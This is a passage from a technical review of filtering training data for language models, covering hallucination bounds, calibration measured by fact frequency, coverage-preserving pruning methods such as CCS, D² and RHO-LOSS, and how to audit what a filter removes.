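2. The share of training statements that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the missing mass. If 200 of 1,000 statements appear once, roughly 20 percent of future statements will be facts that the training data lacked.
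3. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about 20 percent of its probability in total.
4. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of the 20 percent therefore goes to falsehoods.

This gives the bound

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

A model that only repeated its training statements would never hallucinate, but it would give no probability to the 20 percent of future statements that are new. Its miscalibration would therefore be about 0.2, and the bound would fall to zero. The argument doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts that usually appear many times. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the bound becomes trivial once the training corpus is too large relative to the number of plausible unseen statements, unless there is a further assumption about how probable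 unseen facts are.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how hallucination changes with how often facts appear in training. For simple word-pair models trained on film facts, hallucination rose from about 0 to 50 percent as the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100 percent. They also fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. When they repeated a random 5 percent of the examples ten times in the last third of training for one of these models, T5-small, miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by about 40 percent.

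Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after this change, whereas it kept slowly improving under ordinary training. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by concentrating probability on facts the model has learned well, so the model less often generates statements it is unsure about.

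An uncertainty filter might have a similar effect, but Miao and Kearns repeated examples rather than removing them. They expect that repeating facts seen only once would work even better, and an uncertainty filter is likely to drop those facts. Removing them could still reduce falsehoods in unprompted text, since a model calibrated to the filtered data would reserve less probability for unseen statements. But if a user asked about a removed fact, the model wouldn't know it and might guess. The theorem is about unprompted generation, so it doesn't show that overconfidence is useful when answering questions.

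### What to measure

A study of filtering should report calibration error separately for common and rare subjects, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model gives every answer 80 percent confidence. It answers 85 percent of questions about common subjects correctly and 35 percent of questions about rare ones. Common subjects make up 90 percent of the test, so overall accuracy is 80 percent and the overall calibration error is zero. But the model is underconfident by 5 points on common subjects and overconfident by 45 points on rare ones.

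Researchers should count how often each subject appears before filtering, then use the filter's rule to mark which test examples it would keep or remove, without discarding any. They can then measure calibration error in each frequency band for both groups. Random pruning should again serve as the baseline. If researchers report results only for test examples the filter would keep, they can't detect overconfidence on the kinds it removes.

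Each measurement should cover both the model's probabilities and its stated confidence, and should include AUROC as well as calibration error. Before its training, Gemma could have been well calibrated on average by stating 57 percent confidence in every trivia answer, but no one could have used that to tell which answers to trust. To assess hedging, evaluators should compare how often the model corrects itself in right and wrong answers, and check how many of those corrections fix an error. They should count refusals separately, because a model can look well calibrated on the questions it answers while declining many it could have answered correctly.

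As with tests of rare facts, each frequency band needs many questions. Small samples also bias calibration error upwards, because it adds up the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance differences don't cancel. A model would then look miscalibrated on rare subjects simply because the test had few questions about them.

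## How can confusing data be filtered with less loss?

Developers can reduce the loss by keeping examples from every level of difficulty, adding back a random sample of what the filter rejects, or giving confusing examples less weight instead of deleting them. Most of these methods come from research on image classifiers, where some produce large gains. Results on language models are mixed, and random selection often works just as well. With any of these methods, developers can audit the filter to see what it removed.

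### Keeping examples from every score level

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, wanted to prevent the collapse in accuracy that occurs when a rule keeps only a small set of the hardest images. Their method, CCS, works in three steps:

1. It discards a set share of the hardest examples.
2. It divides the remaining range of difficulty scores into 50 intervals of equal width.
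3. It gives each interval the same budget and picks examples at random within it. If an interval has too few examples, CCS keeps them all and shares the surplus among the other intervals.

Suppose there are four intervals, with 1,000, 300, 60 and 10 examples, and the budget is 100. CCS keeps 30, 30, 30 and 10. Random pruning would keep about 73, 22, 4 and 1.

The table shows accuracy after removing 90 percent of the images. The score for the first two datasets was the number of forgetting events, and for ImageNet it was the average gap during training between the labelled class and the next most likely one.

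| Dataset | All data | Random | Hardest only | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 79.0% | 34.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.2% | 44.8% | 15.9% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet | 73.5% | 52.3% | 9.9% | 57.4% |

CCS's gains over random pruning are large here but shrink when less data is removed. With 30 percent of ImageNet removed, the two methods were within about 0.1 points of each other.

Zheng and colleagues also tried removing only the hardest CIFAR-10 images, which is close to what a filter for certainty does. With half the images removed, accuracy was 88.5 percent, compared with 93.4 percent for random pruning. With 90 percent removed, accuracy was 80.6 percent, slightly above random pruning but well below CCS.

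CCS does not protect every kind of rare example. At 90 percent pruning, accuracy was highest when the team first discarded the hardest 30 percent of CIFAR-10 and the hardest half of CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, so most of the images discarded from it in this step were probably labeled correctly. When the team kept at least half of CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest without this first step.

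The method also takes a lot of computation. The scores require training on the full dataset, and finding the best share to discard requires several more training runs. Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, found that on two large image collections, standard score-based pruning took longer than one ordinary training run on all the data. They reduced the time by scoring a random fifth of the images and estimating the other scores from similar images, which lowered accuracy slightly. Those estimates are probably least reliable for rare images, which have few close neighbours.

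### Balancing difficulty and variety

CCS looks only at scores, so it can keep several near-duplicates with the same difficulty. Maharana, Yadav and Bansal (2023), in *D² Pruning*, also use the similarity between examples. Their method links each example to its nearest neighbours and raises its difficulty score xᵢ by a share of theirs:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ eᵢⱼ · xⱼ

where eᵢⱼ is close to 1 for very similar examples and close to 0 for dissimilar ones. The method then picks the example with the highest score, lowers the scores of that example's neighbours, and repeats.

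Suppose two nearly identical pictures each have a difficulty of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and a third picture with no close neighbours has a difficulty of 1.5. The scores become 1.9, 1.9 and 1.5. After the method picks one of the pair, the other's score falls to 1.9 − 0.9 · 1.9, or 0.19, so the method picks the third picture next.

With 80 percent of ImageNet removed, training on the images D² kept gave 65.9 percent accuracy, compared with 64.5 for CCS and 62.5 for random pruning. With 90 percent removed, CCS did better. The team also fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on 2,000 film reviews to tell positive from negative ones. Trained on a tenth of the reviews, it reached 90.3 percent accuracy when D² chose them, 81.3 when they were chosen at random, and 51.3 when they were the ones with the highest entropy. Guessing would give about 50. On a harder test of logical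 relations between sentences, D² and random pruning tied at 40.3 percent.

D² measures similarity using a model's internal representations, which can be misleading. In one group of ImageNet pictures, it left out the dolphins because they resembled a water landscape it had already kept.

### Coverage in language-model fine-tuning

*Rethinking Data Selection* (November 2026) tested these ideas on two larger language models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, by fine-tuning them on between 1 and 75 percent of the data in three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random selection often matched or beat five rules that prefer difficult examples, including one based on perplexity.

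To explain this, the researchers grouped the training examples into clusters by the model's internal representations. They then compared each cluster's share of the full data, P, with its share of the selected data, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

The divergence is zero if each cluster has the same share of the selection as of the full data. It is 0.10 if two clusters each make up half of the full data but 90 and 10 percent of the selection. Random selection always had the lowest average divergence. Higher divergence went with lower accuracy for both models on all three datasets (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90), but these correlations don't prove that poor coverage caused the lower accuracy.

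The paper's own method groups the data into as many clusters as there are examples to keep, then picks one example from each. It outperformed the difficulty rules and D², but was about level with random selection. On Tülu 3, a much more varied mixture of instructions, it beat every other method when only a small part of the data was kept. A random sample of a varied mixture can easily miss some of its smaller parts.

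None of these rules keeps only the most certain examples, so the study doesn't measure how much coverage would help such a filter. It suggests that a developer who only needs a smaller fine-tuning set should start with a random sample, and consider clustering if the data cover many subjects. Moser and colleagues suggest dividing the budget between coverage and difficulty, because selecting for coverage alone can miss examples near the boundary between classes.

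### Adding random examples

Ayed and Hayou prove that when pruning by a score keeps too small a share of the data, a sufficiently flexible model trained on what remains stays worse than the best possible model, however much data the developer collects. The theorem covers two-class problems in which some inputs can have either label and the score differs between those labels. It applies whether the score favours easy or hard examples. Random pruning has no such limit, so with enough data it produces a better model.

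A second theorem covers scores that ignore the label. Under mild conditions, strong pruning with any such score fails in the same way on at least one dataset. The proof places most of the data where the score rejects it. Neither theorem gives the share at which a real filter starts to fail, and the first may require unrealistically large models.

Developers can reduce the loss by adding back a weighted random sample of the rejected examples. If a developer keeps 70 percent of the data and reserves a tenth of that for the sample, the filter selects 63 percent and the sample supplies 7 percent. The sample represents the 37 percent that the filter rejected, so each sampled example gets a weight of 37/7, or about 5.3. On average, the weighted training data match the original distribution, including its errors.

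Ayed and Hayou tested the repair on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three scores that favour hard or uncertain images. Used alone, all three did worse than random pruning when less than about 30 percent of the data remained. Adding random examples consistently improved their results, and the best mix sometimes beat random pruning, though not always by a significant margin. Finding that mix takes further experiments. In a simulation that kept only 10 percent of the data, random pruning did better than score-based pruning, with or without the repair.

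### Comparing with a reference model

A high loss doesn't show whether a model could still learn an example. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, estimate this with a second model, trained on separate data from the same source. Their method, RHO-LOSS, scores an example by its excess loss:

excess loss = loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model

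At each step, the method draws a large batch, keeps the examples with the highest excess loss, and trains on those. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Example | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 |
| Rare fact the reference model knows | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Rare fact the reference model doesn't know | 4.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 |

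A filter on the current loss would treat the last three examples alike. A filter on excess loss would keep the third but still reject the fourth, which looks exactly like a wrong label.

The fourth case is likely when the reference model trains on a small sample. If five documents state a fact, the chance that a random tenth of the corpus contains none of them is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. With 20 documents, it is 12 percent. Mindermann and colleagues see skipping unusual examples as an advantage of the method, because such examples are less likely to appear in a test. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023), which builds on this method, also notes that outliers get low scores along with noise. Skipping outliers is reasonable if the goal is a low average loss, but it sacrifices rare facts, which are common as a group.

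On Clothing-1M, a collection of about a million web photographs with many wrong labels, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than ordinary training and reached 2 percent higher accuracy. The reference model was small and only 62 percent accurate. But each step takes more computation, because the model has to score the whole large batch. If it keeps a tenth of each batch, scoring takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training on the kept examples, so the 18-fold reduction in steps would reduce computation only about fourfold.

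In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) use excess loss to select individual tokens. Their Rho-1 models process the whole text but train only on the 60 or 70 percent of tokens with the highest excess loss. The reference model for mathematics was trained on 500 million tokens of selected and machine-written maths text. After further pretraining on mathematical web pages, a 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1 percent on nine tests, compared with 21.6 percent for a model trained on every token. In a similar experiment on general text and code, the average over 15 tests rose by 6.8 points.

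Some of the gain in mathematics probably came from the reference model's specialised training data, which steered the selection towards text like the test problems. In another experiment, the researchers trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model, then used its loss and entropy to select tokens and remove noise. The average score on six maths tests rose only from 21.5 to 24.8 percent. This is direct evidence that filtering single tokens by uncertainty can help a language model, but the tests did not cover rare facts.

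Excess loss did less well in fine-tuning. In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) trained small language models on a quarter of the tokens, chosen by loss, entropy, excess loss or at random. Choosing the tokens with the highest loss was the only method that consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on questions like those in the training data, but it made the models worse at other tasks. The team largely fixed this by also training the models to match an ordinarily fine-tuned copy's predictions on the remaining tokens. Those tokens, though less useful than the high-loss ones in that experiment, still helped preserve general ability.

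### Lower weights, temporary removal and masking

Developers can also keep every confusing example but give it less weight. In the earlier example with 70 As and 30 Bs, deleting the Bs leads a model to predict A with a confidence of 1. If each B counts half as much as an A, the confidence is 70 / (70 + 15), or about 0.82. This is still too high, but the model still gives B some probability. However, errors among the Bs also keep half their influence.

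Another option is to leave examples out temporarily. *InfoBatch* (2023) randomly skips some low-scoring examples in each epoch and gives more weight to the low-scoring ones that remain, which keeps the average update about the same as with the full data. Its low-scoring examples are easy ones, but a developer could treat confusing examples the same way. If training skips a random 70 percent of the confusing examples in each epoch and multiplies the loss on the rest of them by 3.3, each one has a 2.8 percent chance (0.7¹⁰) of never appearing in ten epochs.

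This saves computation but doesn't remove noise, since wrong labels have the same average influence as before. It also depends on repeated passes through the data, because in single-pass pretraining a skipped document is never used.

Masking excludes parts of a document from the loss without discarding the whole document. If one name in a 300-token page is very surprising, a developer can mask that name and train on the rest. The name stays in the model's input, so the model can still learn from a later sentence about the person's birthplace. But if the page says who designed a bridge and the masked name is the designer's, the model doesn't learn to give that name as the answer. Removing unfamiliar claims from fine-tuning answers has the same limitation. Masking also saves little computation, as Liu, Benjamin and Zador point out, because the model still has to process the full text.

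Two simpler changes are to set a quota for each class and to keep only text in the middle of the perplexity range. Quotas protect only groups that the developer has named, and keeping the middle range still excludes the most surprising text.

### How to audit a filter

An audit compares what the filter keeps with what random pruning of the same size would keep. Suppose a filter removes 30 percent of a million documents but 70 percent of a 2,000-document slice of them, such as pages in one dialect or about one region. The filter leaves 600 documents in the slice, while random pruning would leave about 1,400.

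Developers should compare removal rates across slices of the data. They should define the slices before filtering, by source, language, subject, length and how often a document's main names appear in the corpus, and not by the filter's own score. In the example, random variation in the number of documents left would rarely exceed 40, so chance can't explain a shortfall of 800.

A single measure of coverage for the whole corpus would miss this. The slice makes up 0.2 percent of the corpus before filtering and 0.09 percent after, so if the slice is one cluster and everything else is another, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.0001.

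**Reviewers can read a random sample of what the filter removed.** The sample has to come from the slice, because 200 documents drawn from all 300,000 removed would include only about one from it. If reviewers read 200 of the slice's 1,400 removed documents and judge a quarter of them to be junk, the filter removed about 1,050 good documents from the slice. Random pruning would have removed only about 600 documents from it, good and bad. Reviewers should also see some documents that the filter kept, without knowing which are which, so that the filter's decision doesn't influence their judgement.

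Developers can test what a filter removed by training one small model on the 300,000 removed documents and another on 300,000 random documents from the original corpus, with the same number of tokens. If the first model does better on questions about the slice, the filter removed material that a model can learn from. A poor result is harder to interpret, because a network can learn almost nothing from the hardest images in a dataset without easier ones alongside them, even when the hard images are correctly labeled.

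**Developers should train one model on the filtered data and another on a random control.** The control should have the same number of documents and tokens as the filtered data, because a filter may remove mostly short pages. Developers should repeat both runs with different random seeds and report accuracy and calibration for each slice. A third run can test whether removing documents from a slice hurt performance on it. In the example, developers would put back 800 of the documents removed from the slice and take out 800 random documents from the rest. This changes only about 0.1 percent of the training data, so an improvement on the slice would suggest that the missing documents had caused the loss.

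The first two steps need no training and can rule out a bad filter early. The other two need at least six training runs if the main comparison uses two seeds, or seven if one run restores some of the slice's documents.

### What an audit can't detect

An audit can miss losses in slices that nobody thought to define. Automatic clustering helps only if it separates the right things. A cluster that combines dolphins with empty water would hide the loss of the dolphins. When a slice is very small, losses are hard to attribute to the filter. If only one document states a fact, even random pruning would lose it 30 percent of the time. And if an audit tests 1,000 slices at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 50 will appear to differ from the overall removal rate by chance alone.

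Reviewers can recognise garbled text more easily than a true but obscure fact or a sound but unusual argument, so they may reject some of the same documents as the filter. Subject experts would make fewer such mistakes, but no team has experts in everything a web corpus contains.

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Small models gain more from filtering because they have less capacity, and they may fail to learn rare facts even from the full data. A filter could therefore pass the audit with a small model but still remove facts that a larger model would have learned.

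The audit also starts with the corpus as it stands just before the filter. Most web corpora have already gone through language detection, rules against unusual characters and duplicate removal. If those steps had cut the slice from 20,000 documents to 2,000, the audit would not show it.
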